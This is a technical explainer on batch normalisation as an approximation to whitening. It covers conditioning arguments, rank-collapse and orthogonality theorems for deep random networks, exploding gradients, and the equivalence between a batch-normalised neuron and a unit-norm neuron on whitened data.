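# Batch normalisation as whitening, and its effect on the functions a deep network can represent

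## What are whitening and batch normalisation?

Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer in a neural network that rescales the values passing through it to keep their averages and spreads similar throughout training. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error. For each unit, BN takes the pre-activations over a small batch of training examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

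In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed the layer as a substitute for whitening that takes less computation. Whitening is an older statistical procedure that, unlike BN, also removes the correlations between features. This difference matters when applying theories about whitened inputs to real networks, or when asking whether BN changes what a network computes as well as how quickly it trains.

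BN is still standard in image networks such as ResNets, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and *XQC* (2025) applies it in reinforcement learning, but language models mostly use layer normalisation or RMSNorm. Layer normalisation standardises each example using the mean and variance of its own features. RMSNorm divides the features by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists it in the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. BN suits sequences poorly, partly because it can leak information between the examples in a batch, according to *SeeDNorm* (2025).

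### Covariance, standardisation and whitening

In a data set where each example is a vector x of d numbers, called features, let μ be the vector of feature means. The feature covariance Σ is a d × d matrix with the variance of each feature on its diagonal. The entry for features i and j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) over the examples, which is positive when the two features tend to rise together. Dividing that entry by both features' standard deviations gives their correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

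Standardisation treats each feature alone: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Every variance becomes 1, and the correlations stay as they were. Whitening removes the correlations too:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Here Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of Σ, is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹. The covariance of z is then Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2), which equals the identity matrix I. Inputs with this covariance are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction.

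The eigenvectors of Σ are the perpendicular axes along which the cloud of data points stretches, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, then Σ = UΛUᵀ and Σ^(−1/2) = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. When we multiply the data by Σ^(−1/2), Uᵀ rotates it onto the axes of the cloud, Λ^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and U rotates it back.

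The last rotation is optional. Once the cloud is equally wide in all directions, turning it changes nothing about its covariance: if z has covariance I and Q is any rotation, Qz has covariance QIQᵀ = I. There are therefore infinitely many whitening matrices. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write the general condition as WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and its solutions as W = QΣ^(−1/2), where Q may be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Two choices are common:

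- ZCA whitening (zero-phase component analysis) sets Q = I, which gives the formula above. Of all whitening transformations it keeps the new features closest to the original ones in mean squared distance.
- PCA whitening (principal component analysis) leaves out the rotation back, so W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The new features follow the axes of the cloud in order of variance, which is useful for compressing data.

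The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening can decide whether a network trains at all, though it may be only a matter of convenience for a data set that is whitened once. In *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a layer that whitens the features afresh within each batch. With PCA whitening, two axes with similar variances could swap places from one batch to the next, so that the same example reached the next layer with its features in a different order. On handwritten digits, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did little better than random guessing, while one with ZCA whitening trained faster than one without whitening.

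### Why whitened inputs speed up gradient descent

The argument comes from a model simple enough to solve exactly, which Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990) analysed in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*. The model is a single linear unit with weights w, output wᵀx and target y, and its loss is the average of ½(y − wᵀx)² over the training examples. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Here it is the average of xxᵀ, which equals the feature covariance Σ when the inputs have mean zero. It does not depend on the targets or the current weights.

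Suppose we train the weights by gradient descent with step size η, and measure their distance from the best weights along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ. Each step multiplies that distance by (1 − ηλ), so after k steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of it remains.

Gradient descent uses the same step size η in every direction. If η exceeds 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, the error along the steepest direction grows. Setting η = 1/λmax avoids this and removes the error along the steepest direction in one step, but each step leaves a fraction 1 − λmin/λmax of the error along the flattest direction, where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. The number of steps needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to λmax/λmin, the condition number of Σ. With whitened inputs, all the eigenvalues equal 1, so gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the solution in one step.

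Newton's method achieves the same effect as whitening without changing the data. It preconditions the gradient, multiplying it by the inverse of the Hessian before each step. For linear least squares, *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) shows that gradient descent on whitened data and Newton's method on the original data make exactly the same predictions if they start from the same initial outputs.

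Centring alone can greatly reduce the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Le Cun and colleagues considered N independent features that share a mean m and a variance v, with a large amount of data. Without centring, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of Nm² + v, and all the others equal v. For 100 features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 1/12, so the condition number is 301. Subtracting the mean reduces it to 1. Features in this range are common because the logistic function, an early choice of nonlinearity, outputs numbers between 0 and 1. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) show that, for a unit that also learns a constant term, centring followed by whitening turns the whole Hessian into the identity, whose condition number is also 1.

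### A worked example with two features

Suppose two features have standard deviations 1 and 10 and a correlation of 0.9. Their variances are 1 and 100, and their covariance is 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9. The eigenvalues of Σ solve λ² − 101λ + 19 = 0, which gives about 100.81 and 0.188. The table compares three treatments of the centred features, with step size 1/λmax.

| Inputs | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Steps to cut the slowest error a hundredfold |
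|---|---|---|---|
| Centred only | 100.81 and 0.188 | about 535 | about 2,460 |
| Standardised | 1.9 and 0.1 | 19 | about 85 |
| Whitened | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Standardisation removes most of the ill-conditioning here, because most of it came from the mismatch in scale. The rest is due to correlation. For two standardised features with a positive correlation ρ, the condition number is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.99 would leave it at 199. If the features already share a scale, standardisation doesn't help. Huang and colleagues note that when activations are almost perfectly correlated, standardising barely improves the conditioning, but whitening still works.

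Standardisation replaces the centred features x₁ and x₂ with x₁ and x₂/10, while ZCA whitening replaces them with 2.286x₁ − 0.197x₂ and −0.197x₁ + 0.117x₂. Each whitened feature combines x₁ and x₂, so no operation on one feature at a time can produce it.

### From one unit to a deep network

Le Cun and colleagues extended their result to networks with several layers by treating each unit as if it minimised a local loss. The Hessian of that loss involves the covariance of the signals arriving from the layer below. This argument is looser than the one for a single linear unit, since all the layers change together and the nonlinearities make the loss non-quadratic. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) provides some direct support, reporting a wider spread of Hessian eigenvalues with ordinary inputs than with whitened ones for a three-layer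 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Whitening the data before training whitens only the first layer's inputs. The inputs to every later layer depend on the weights of the layers before it, which change at each step. Choosing the initial weights carefully can give the pre-activations a suitable mean and variance throughout the network, but Hoedt, Hochreiter and Klambauer (2022) point out in *Normalization is Dead, Long Live Normalization!* that this property disappears as the weights change.

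Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the inputs to every layer to be whitened throughout training. They aimed to reduce "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change. They expected training to go faster if layers did not have to keep readjusting to this shift, but later experiments cast doubt on this explanation of why batch normalisation helps.

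Normalisation has to be part of the network so that the gradient includes its effects. Ioffe and Szegedy illustrate the problem with renormalising activations between gradient steps, using a layer that adds a learned constant b to its input and then subtracts the mean. If the gradient is computed without the subtraction, gradient descent increases b to reduce the loss. The subtraction cancels the increase, so the loss doesn't change, and the next step increases b again. In their early experiments, models with normalisation outside the gradient step diverged.

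For full whitening that is expensive. It requires the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs, its inverse square root, and the derivatives of both, and in principle it requires them over the whole training set after every update. A layer with 512 features has 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, of which only 512 are variances. Ioffe and Szegedy also objected that whitening is not differentiable everywhere. They made two simplifications:

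- BN normalises each feature separately, to mean 0 and variance 1, and ignores the correlations. They cited earlier work in which this sped up convergence even though the features stayed correlated.
- BN estimates the mean and variance from the current mini-batch, the small random sample of examples that gradient descent uses for one step, instead of the whole training set.

Mini-batch estimates would be poorly suited to full whitening. Ioffe and Szegedy used mini-batches of 32 in their main experiments, which give a covariance matrix of rank at most 31. With 512 features, that matrix has no inverse, so whitening would need a correction to make it invertible. Estimating each feature's variance separately avoids this problem.

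### The algorithm

During training, BN carries out these steps for each feature, given its values x₁ to xₘ on the m examples of a mini-batch:

1. Compute the mean μ of the m values.
2. Compute their variance σ², the average of (xᵢ − μ)².
3. Standardise each value: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Apply the scale and shift: yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β.

Gradient descent learns γ and β along with the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added them so that the layer could undo the standardisation, and they argued that this preserves the network's capacity. The gradient also passes through μ and σ², since both depend on the weights that precede the normalisation.

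Suppose a feature takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a mini-batch. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the standardised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. If the value 8 were instead in a mini-batch with 10, 12 and 14, its standardised value would be −1.34 rather than 1.34. So during training, the output for one example depends on the other examples in its mini-batch.

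At inference, when the trained network makes predictions, this dependence is undesirable. It would also make predictions on single examples impossible: the mean of one value is the value itself, and subtracting it always leaves zero. BN therefore switches to fixed statistics. Ioffe and Szegedy average the mini-batch means to get E[x], and average the mini-batch variances and multiply by m/(m − 1), the usual correction for small samples, to get Var[x]. A common alternative is to keep running averages during training. The layer then computes

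y = ax + c, with a = γ/√(Var[x] + ε) and c = β − aE[x]

The numbers a and c no longer change, so at inference BN is just a fixed rescaling and shift of each feature.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. BN treats the output of each filter, called a channel, as a single feature, and computes its mean and variance over all positions in all images of the mini-batch. For 32 images with 14 × 14 positions each, that is 6,272 values per channel. Each channel has one γ and one β.

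Ioffe and Szegedy placed BN between the weighted sum and the nonlinearity. If u is the input to a layer, W its weights and g its nonlinearity, the layer computes g(BN(Wu)). It needs no separate constant term, because subtracting the mean would cancel it and β adds a constant afterwards. They chose to normalise the weighted sums, or pre-activations, because these tend to have a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution, and fixing the mean and variance can keep such a distribution fairly steady.

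The least-squares argument applies less directly to BN when BN is placed before the nonlinearity, because the argument concerns the numbers that the weights multiply, and the next layer's weights multiply the nonlinearity's outputs. The common ReLU nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its outputs have a mean of about 0.4, so they are neither centred nor white.

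### Function class and inductive bias

Everything so far concerns speed. A layer that transforms its inputs might also affect a network's function class, which is the set of input-output functions that the architecture can compute under some setting of its parameters. It might also affect the inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and its training to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Evidence about one of these three effects does not settle the other two.

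Rescaling a linear unit's inputs can change the function it learns without changing the class of functions it can represent. With two inputs, that class contains every function of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Dividing the second input by 10 leaves the class unchanged, because a weight ten times as large undoes the division. But suppose the training data consist of one example, the input (1, 10) with target 1, and gradient descent starts from zero weights. On the original inputs, it converges to weights of about 0.0099 and 0.099. With the second input divided by 10, it converges to 0.5 and 0.5. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but for a new input (1, 0), the first predicts about 0.01 and the second predicts 0.5.

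## Does batch normalisation decorrelate what each layer sees?

A single BN layer does not decorrelate features, because it only standardises them. A stack of many BN layers with random weights between them does something closer to whitening. It stops the examples in a batch from becoming nearly identical, and in some networks it makes them almost orthogonal. However, features can remain correlated even when examples are orthogonal. The theorems behind this effect also describe networks before training, and most of these theorems are for networks without nonlinearities.

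### One layer

The learned scale γ does not remove the correlations that remain after standardisation, because multiplying a feature by γ changes its covariances and its standard deviation by the same factor. In *Iterative Normalization*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe BN as stretching the data along the feature axes, and whitening as stretching it along the eigenvectors of Σ.

Correlations can come from the weights as well as from the data. If a layer's inputs are perfectly white, the correlation between two units' pre-activations equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. With 512 inputs and independent, zero-mean random weights, that cosine is typically around 0.04, but BN does not keep it small during training. Two units that learn similar weights will have strongly correlated pre-activations, both before and after BN.

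When BN comes before the nonlinearity, as it usually does, ReLU makes the next layer's inputs less white by giving them a large positive component, as Fei, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *MimicNorm*. In the least-squares model, this offset would slow gradient descent considerably. If d pre-activations were independent and standard normal, the average of xxᵀ for their ReLU outputs x would have a condition number of 1 + d/(π − 1), or about 240 for 512 features.

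This offset does no harm if the next layer also has BN, because subtracting the mean of the pre-activations has the same effect as subtracting the mean of the inputs. But the correlations remain. ReLU reduces a correlation of 0.9 between two Gaussian pre-activations only to about 0.87.

Direct measurements of feature correlations in trained BN networks seem to be rare. The closest comes from Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*. Let H be the matrix of a layer's activations, with a row for each of the d features and a column for each of the n examples, and let M = HHᵀ/n, which is the feature covariance if the features have mean zero. They computed

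r = (sum of the eigenvalues of M)² / (sum of their squares)

The number r is d if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero, so it measures roughly how many directions the data vary in. For standardised features, r equals d² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each feature's correlation of 1 with itself. In 32-layer networks with 128 units per layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small pictures of clothing, r mostly stayed at its initial order of magnitude throughout training. This suggests that training neither undoes the state BN creates at initialisation nor whitens the features.

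### Rank collapse without batch normalisation

That initial state depends on depth. In a linear network without BN, the activations at layer ℓ are the inputs multiplied by ℓ random weight matrices. The ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values of such a product grows exponentially with ℓ. (The singular values of H are the square roots of the eigenvalues of HHᵀ.) After rescaling, H therefore approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every example lies on the same line through the origin, so the direction of an example's activations carries no information about the example.

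Daneshmand and colleagues showed that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not prevent rank collapse in linear networks unless the weighted branch shrinks with depth. With Gaussian weights and a fixed branch strength below 1, the rescaled activations still converge to rank one.

Rank collapse also affects the gradients. For a single example, the gradient with respect to an output unit's weights is that unit's error times the vector of last-layer activations. If all these vectors lie on one line, so do the gradients, and every example can only move the weights along that line. On Fashion-MNIST, ReLU networks with 128 units per layer and more than about 10 layers learned essentially nothing in 75 passes through the data. With BN, the rank stayed high and accuracy fell only slightly by 32 layers.

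### Why normalising each feature helps

BN counteracts the collapse even though it normalises each feature separately. With random weights, every unit computes a random mixture of the patterns in the batch. The strongest pattern dominates most units, but a few give it little weight, so their pre-activations are small. BN divides each unit's pre-activations by their standard deviation, which enlarges the small ones and so strengthens the weaker patterns relative to the dominant one.

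Two examples in a very wide linear network show how quickly this works. If we leave out the mean subtraction, as most of the theory does, and the cosine between the examples' activations is c, then after one more layer of Gaussian weights and BN it becomes

(√(1 + c) − √(1 − c)) / (√(1 + c) + √(1 − c))

The cosine between the two examples starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.50, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07 over the next four layers. Without BN, it would stay at 0.8 in an infinitely wide linear network, and in a network of finite width random fluctuations would eventually align the two examples.

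### The rank theorem

Daneshmand and colleagues turned this effect into a guarantee about rank. They studied linear networks in which each layer computes BN(H + sWH), where s sets the strength of the weighted branch and BN omits the mean subtraction. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

- The input matrix has full rank d. A linear network can never raise the rank, so some condition of this kind is unavoidable.
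- The weights are independent draws from a bounded distribution that is symmetric around zero and has variance 1.
- The strength s is sufficiently small.
- As depth grows, the distribution of the activations has a single possible equilibrium.

Averaged over infinitely many layers, r is then at least √((1 − θ)d), where θ is a constant below 1 that depends on the equilibrium. In simulations, θ is below 0.9 once d exceeds 10. The bound does not weaken with depth, and it grows as the square root of the width as long as θ does not rise with width. Because r never exceeds the rank, the rank is also at least of order √d at every finite layer.

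The proof tracks the sum of the squared entries of M from layer to layer, in four steps:

1. BN sets each diagonal entry of M to 1, so its eigenvalues sum to d, and r is d² divided by the sum of squared entries. A low r therefore requires a large sum.
2. The activations at each layer depend only on those at the layer before and on fresh random weights, so they form a Markov chain. The average over many layers equals the average under the chain's equilibrium distribution.
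3. At equilibrium, the expected change in the sum from one layer to the next must be zero. Expanding that change for small s shows that this is possible only if the average sum of the cubed eigenvalues is at most d²/(1 − θ).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average sum of squared entries is then at most d^(3/2)/√(1 − θ), which gives the bound on r.

This is much weaker than whitening, which would give r = d. For a width of 1,024 and θ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees an r of about 10, which corresponds to a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.3 between features. In simulations by Daneshmand and colleagues, the rank grew as √d, including in networks without skip connections, where the theorem does not apply.

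The assumption about the weights matters in practice. The weights were ordinarily drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. When they were instead drawn from a range of the same width starting at zero, so that every weight was positive, the rank fell sharply despite BN, and the standard image networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 could no longer fit CIFAR-10. The cosine rule for white inputs explains why. Two long weight vectors from the all-positive distribution have a cosine of about 0.75, so even white inputs would produce pre-activations with a correlation of about 0.75, which BN would not remove. The decorrelating effect therefore needs weights that mix the features in independent, balanced ways, a property that training does not have to preserve.

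It is less clear how much the initial rank matters for learning. As evidence that it does, Daneshmand and colleagues adjusted the weights of networks without BN to increase r before training. Deep networks adjusted this way trained faster than networks with BN. Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, reran the comparison of depths with the original code and found a confound. The code's default initial weights were too small for ReLU networks, so the signal shrank as well as losing rank. With a standard initialisation that corrects this, networks without BN reached high training accuracy even though their initial representations had low rank. A high initial rank may still help, but it cannot be the main reason for BN's success if networks with a low initial rank also train well.

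### Examples become orthogonal with depth

A year after the rank theorem, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved a more precise result about the angles between examples. It concerns the sample Gram matrix K = HᵀH, an n × n matrix that contains the inner products between the activations of different examples. If K is a multiple of the identity, the examples are orthogonal and equally long. They measured the distance from this state by the orthogonality gap V, the square root of the sum of squared entries of

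K/tr(K) − I/n

where tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal entries of K.

Their network alternates Gaussian weight matrices with BN, again without nonlinearities or mean subtraction. Its width d is at least the batch size n. They also assumed that the smallest singular value of H, after scaling the squared singular values to sum to 1, is at least α > 0 at every layer. This means that the examples never come close to being linearly dependent. They did not prove this condition, but relied on the earlier work on rank, which supports it when the width is at least of order n². The expected gap after ℓ + 1 layers is then at most

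2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d)

The first term decays exponentially with depth, leaving the second as a floor that rises with batch size and falls with the square root of the width.

The proof makes the earlier intuition about strong and weak patterns exact. Let σ₁² to σₙ² be the eigenvalues of K at one layer, with σₙ² the smallest. Because a Gaussian matrix looks the same after any rotation, each row of WH has the coordinates σ₁w₁ to σₙwₙ along the eigenvectors of K, where the w's are independent Gaussian numbers. BN divides the row by its length. The next K is the average of d such rows, each multiplied by its own transpose, so for large d it lies close to its expectation. That expectation has the same eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the averages of

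σᵢ²wᵢ² / (σ₁²w₁² + … + σₙ²wₙ²)

This averaging raises the smallest eigenvalue. Each layer multiplies the gap between this eigenvalue and its ideal value, 1/n, by at most 1 − 2σₙ²/3, up to an error of order 1/√d from the finite width. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives the two terms of the bound.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for networks of ordinary size. The gap V never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when its floor is below 1. Because n squared singular values sum to 1, α is at most 1/√n, and for a batch of 32 the floor drops below 1 only if the width is above about 295,000. The proof applies α to the squared singular value, which makes the true requirement even stricter. The evidence for realistic widths therefore comes from simulations, in which the gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a small constant. That constant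 shrank roughly as the width to the power −0.46, close to the −0.5 in the theorem.

### Orthogonal examples and uncorrelated features

Whitening makes the feature covariance Σ equal to the identity, whereas the orthogonality theorem concerns K. If the features have mean zero, Σ = HHᵀ/n, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of K divided by n. But K is n × n and Σ is d × d, so whether both can be multiples of the identity at once depends on the batch size n and the width d. The table omits the effect of subtracting the mean.

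| Batch size n and width d | Can K be a multiple of the identity? | Can Σ be a multiple of the identity? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| n < d | Yes | No, at least d − n eigenvalues are zero | Orthogonal examples make n eigenvalues of Σ equal |
| n = d | Yes | Yes | Each implies the other |
| n > d | No, at least n − d eigenvalues are zero | Yes | White features make d eigenvalues of K equal |

The examples (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are orthogonal, but their first two features are copies of each other, and so are their last two. Conversely, the four examples (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, so the data are white, but the first and last examples point in opposite directions.

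The theorem of Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach assumes that the layer has at least as many features as the batch has examples (d ≥ n), so it mostly covers cases where the features cannot all be uncorrelated. With 512 features and a batch of 32 exactly orthogonal examples, the root-mean-square correlation between features is still about 0.17. The least-squares argument for whitening uses the covariance over the whole data set, which usually has far more examples than the layer has features. The examples then cannot all be orthogonal, and orthogonality within each small batch does not determine the overall covariance.

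Some terms in this literature obscure the difference. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach proved that the pre-activations approach an isotropic Gaussian distribution over random draws of the weights, with the examples fixed. This does not imply that one network's features are uncorrelated over the data. Fei and colleagues write that BN "whitens" activations because different examples become uncorrelated with depth in infinitely wide ReLU networks, which is again a statement about K.

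Subtracting the mean makes the activation vectors in a batch sum to zero, so they cannot all be nonzero and orthogonal to each other. The closest symmetrical arrangement gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), or about −0.03 for a batch of 32. Subtracting the mean also removes one dimension from the batch, so Σ can be the identity only if the batch has at least d + 1 examples.

### Networks with ReLU

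ReLU changes the limit that K approaches. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, calculated this limit for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weights. Over random draws of the weights, one unit's pre-activations for the different examples in a batch have a joint Gaussian distribution. A single matrix of covariances between examples therefore describes a whole layer, and they tracked this matrix from layer to layer until it stopped changing.

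With ReLU and BN, the limiting cosine between any two examples is about 1/π, or 0.32, for large batches, which corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. For a batch of 10, the predicted angle is 75 degrees. Near the limit, with large batches, each layer reduces the correlations' remaining deviations from their limiting values to about 73% of their previous size. Nachum and colleagues measured typical angles of about 75 degrees after 30 layers in finite random networks. Without the mean subtraction, the angles were about 60 degrees.

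ReLU networks with BN thus avoid collapse but do not make their examples orthogonal. Most of the remaining similarity comes from the shared positive offset of ReLU outputs. If two independent standard Gaussian numbers pass through ReLU, their average product is 1/(2π) and their average square is 1/2, so the ratio is 1/π, the same as the limiting cosine. The next BN layer removes this offset by subtracting the mean, which makes the examples again as close to orthogonal as centred vectors can be.

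Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach had found a similar pattern in experiments with 30-layer ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, on CIFAR-10. With BN, the orthogonality gap shrank with depth and levelled off, but without BN it grew. They conjectured that for any common nonlinearity, K settles near a fixed matrix, with deviations of order 1/√d. In their experiments, that matrix was a multiple of the identity for nonlinearities symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, but not for ReLU.

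Nachum and colleagues then tested the parts of BN separately. Subtracting the mean has an effect at every layer of a ReLU network, but only at the first layer of a linear network, because later layers keep the mean at zero. When they subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, all but one of the examples in a batch collapsed into a single cluster, and the remaining example moved far away in an orthogonal direction.

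Suppose one example already lies far from the others, which form a cluster. For about half the units, the outlier's pre-activation is above the batch mean, and ReLU keeps the outlier while setting most of the cluster to zero. For the other units, ReLU removes the outlier and keeps the cluster, whose values are small because they lie close to the mean. The outlier and the cluster therefore activate different units, and the outlier has a much longer activation vector. Nachum and colleagues proved that this arrangement emerges in a simplified model with one-dimensional inputs, and that it is stable, in expectation, under Gaussian weights. Since full BN gives typical angles of 75 degrees instead of a tight cluster, dividing by the standard deviation seems to keep the examples apart.

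They also proved that a sufficiently wide random ReLU layer gives a batch full rank, with or without BN, as long as no two examples lie on the same line. The linear theory's requirement of full-rank inputs is therefore less restrictive for real networks. However, full rank alone is weak evidence of decorrelation, because a matrix can have full rank when nearly all its variation is in one direction. Measures such as r and V are therefore more informative.

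### Exploding gradients

When each layer of a deep BN network pushes nearly identical examples apart, a tiny change in an input can become a large change in the output, with correspondingly large gradients. Yang and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide, fully connected BN networks without skip connections, gradients at initialisation grow exponentially as they pass back through the layers. They assumed that K settles to a limit with the same cosine between all pairs of examples, as it does for most common nonlinearities. They also treated the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, a common simplification in this theory.

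For ReLU and large batches, the squared size of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), about 1.47, per layer. Over 50 layers, this makes the gradient about 14,000 times larger. Fei and colleagues found that the squared distance between two nearly identical examples grows by the same factor per layer in the forward pass. For a linear network the factor is (n − 2)/(n − 3), which is only 1.03 for a batch of 32. No nonlinearity gives a smaller factor than a linear network, so the gradient grows whatever the activation function.

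Careful scaling of the initial weights can prevent exploding gradients in networks without BN, but it has no effect in networks with BN, because BN divides out any change in the scale of the weights. Yang and colleagues could reduce the explosion, but not eliminate it, by making the nonlinearity closer to linear or by increasing the constant ε in the BN formula. They also found that a single gradient step makes the gradients much more even across layers, unless the initial gradients are large enough to cause numerical errors. This lets shallower networks train adequately. The theorem does not apply to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets.

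The separation also occurs between batches. Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a linear BN network. As depth increased, the representations of the two batches drifted apart until they were nearly unrelated, even for the 63 shared points. This loss of similarity between related inputs can harm generalisation.

*Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) later kept the orthogonality without the gradient explosion by replacing the Gaussian weights with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate the data without stretching it. Its analysis uses linear layers, BN without mean subtraction, and a batch size equal to the width. If the input examples are linearly independent, K approaches a multiple of the identity exponentially with depth, with no error floor due to finite width. Because n = d, Σ does too. In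 this special case, a stack of BN layers does whiten the batch, except for the centring, which this version of BN omits.

Their proof measures the distance from orthogonality by the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues of K. This distance is zero only when all the eigenvalues are equal. Rotations leave it unchanged, and BN can only reduce it. It also limits how much each BN layer can enlarge the gradient. Because the distance decays exponentially with depth, the sum of the logarithms of these enlargements stays bounded however deep the network is. The resulting bound on the expected logarithm of the gradient's size does not depend on depth, which rules out unlimited growth as layers are added. However, the bound grows as the fifth power of the width, so it does not predict practical values.

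The inputs in a batch must be linearly independent to prevent exploding gradients. In experiments by Meterez and colleagues, gradients still exploded when a batch contained the same image twice, though most batches from standard image collections met the condition. Nonlinearities also prevent exact orthogonality and make gradients explode again. For tanh and sine, Meterez and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the inputs to the nonlinearity, by different amounts at different layers, so that the nonlinearity acted almost linearly in much of the network. On CIFAR-10, networks built this way trained to similar accuracy across a wide range of depths, and did much better than purely linear layers with BN. In a 1,000-layer tanh network, the weight matrices of the middle layers stayed almost orthogonal after many training steps, although nothing in the training procedure required it.

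## When is a batch-normalised neuron the same as a neuron on whitened data?

A single neuron with BN computes exactly the same function as a neuron with a unit-length weight vector on whitened data. This holds for any weights, trained or random, whereas the decorrelating effects of BN in deep random networks are approximate and need many layers. The two neurons train differently, however, because the covariance of the original data still affects how quickly gradient descent moves the batch-normalised neuron's weights in each direction.

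### The identity

Suppose the inputs x have mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and a neuron has weights w. Its pre-activation wᵀx has mean wᵀμ and variance σ² = wᵀΣw. This variance equals ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With the exact mean and variance, and without the small constant ε, BN outputs

γwᵀ(x − μ)/‖Σ^(1/2)w‖ + β

The whitened data are z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), so x − μ = Σ^(1/2)z. Because Σ^(1/2) is symmetric, wᵀ(x − μ) equals (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀz. If we define

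u = Σ^(1/2)w / ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖

then the output of BN is

γuᵀz + β

The vector u has length 1 for any w, and every unit vector u corresponds to a weight vector, w = Σ^(−1/2)u. A nonlinearity after BN doesn't affect the equivalence, because it receives the same number in both cases. The derivation uses only means and variances, so the data need not be Gaussian.

If two centred features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the pre-activation of a neuron with weights (1, 1) has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. With weights (1, −1), the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The first neuron's pre-activations are therefore typically about 4.4 times as large as the second's. BN divides each neuron's pre-activations by their standard deviation (1.95 and 0.45), so both variances become 1. In whitened coordinates, the normalised neurons have weight vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

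BN makes the sum and the difference equally large because it acts after the weights have combined the features. Standardising the two inputs could not have done this, because they were already standardised. BN also does not require computing Σ, only the variance of one number.

The constant ε makes the identity approximate, because it multiplies the standardised output by √(σ²/(σ² + ε)), which is close to 1 unless σ² is small. With ε = 0.001 and the weights above shrunk to a tenth of their size, this factor is 0.99 for the sum but 0.82 for the difference, so BN then only partly restores low-variance directions.

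### Weight normalisation

In *Weight Normalization*, Salimans and Kingma (2016) proposed a simpler layer that uses no data statistics. It writes a neuron's weights as gv/‖v‖, where the number g sets their length and the vector v sets only their direction. They noted that this is equivalent to BN for a single layer with whitened inputs. The pre-activation vᵀx then has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖, so BN also divides it by ‖v‖.

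The identity extends their remark to non-white data. BN on any data with an invertible covariance computes the same function as weight normalisation on the whitened data. On the original data the two layers differ, because weight normalisation divides by ‖w‖ and BN by ‖Σ^(1/2)w‖. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length √2, so weight normalisation divides both outputs by the same number. Their standard deviations become 1.38 and 0.32, and the first is still 4.4 times the second.

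### Training keeps the original covariance

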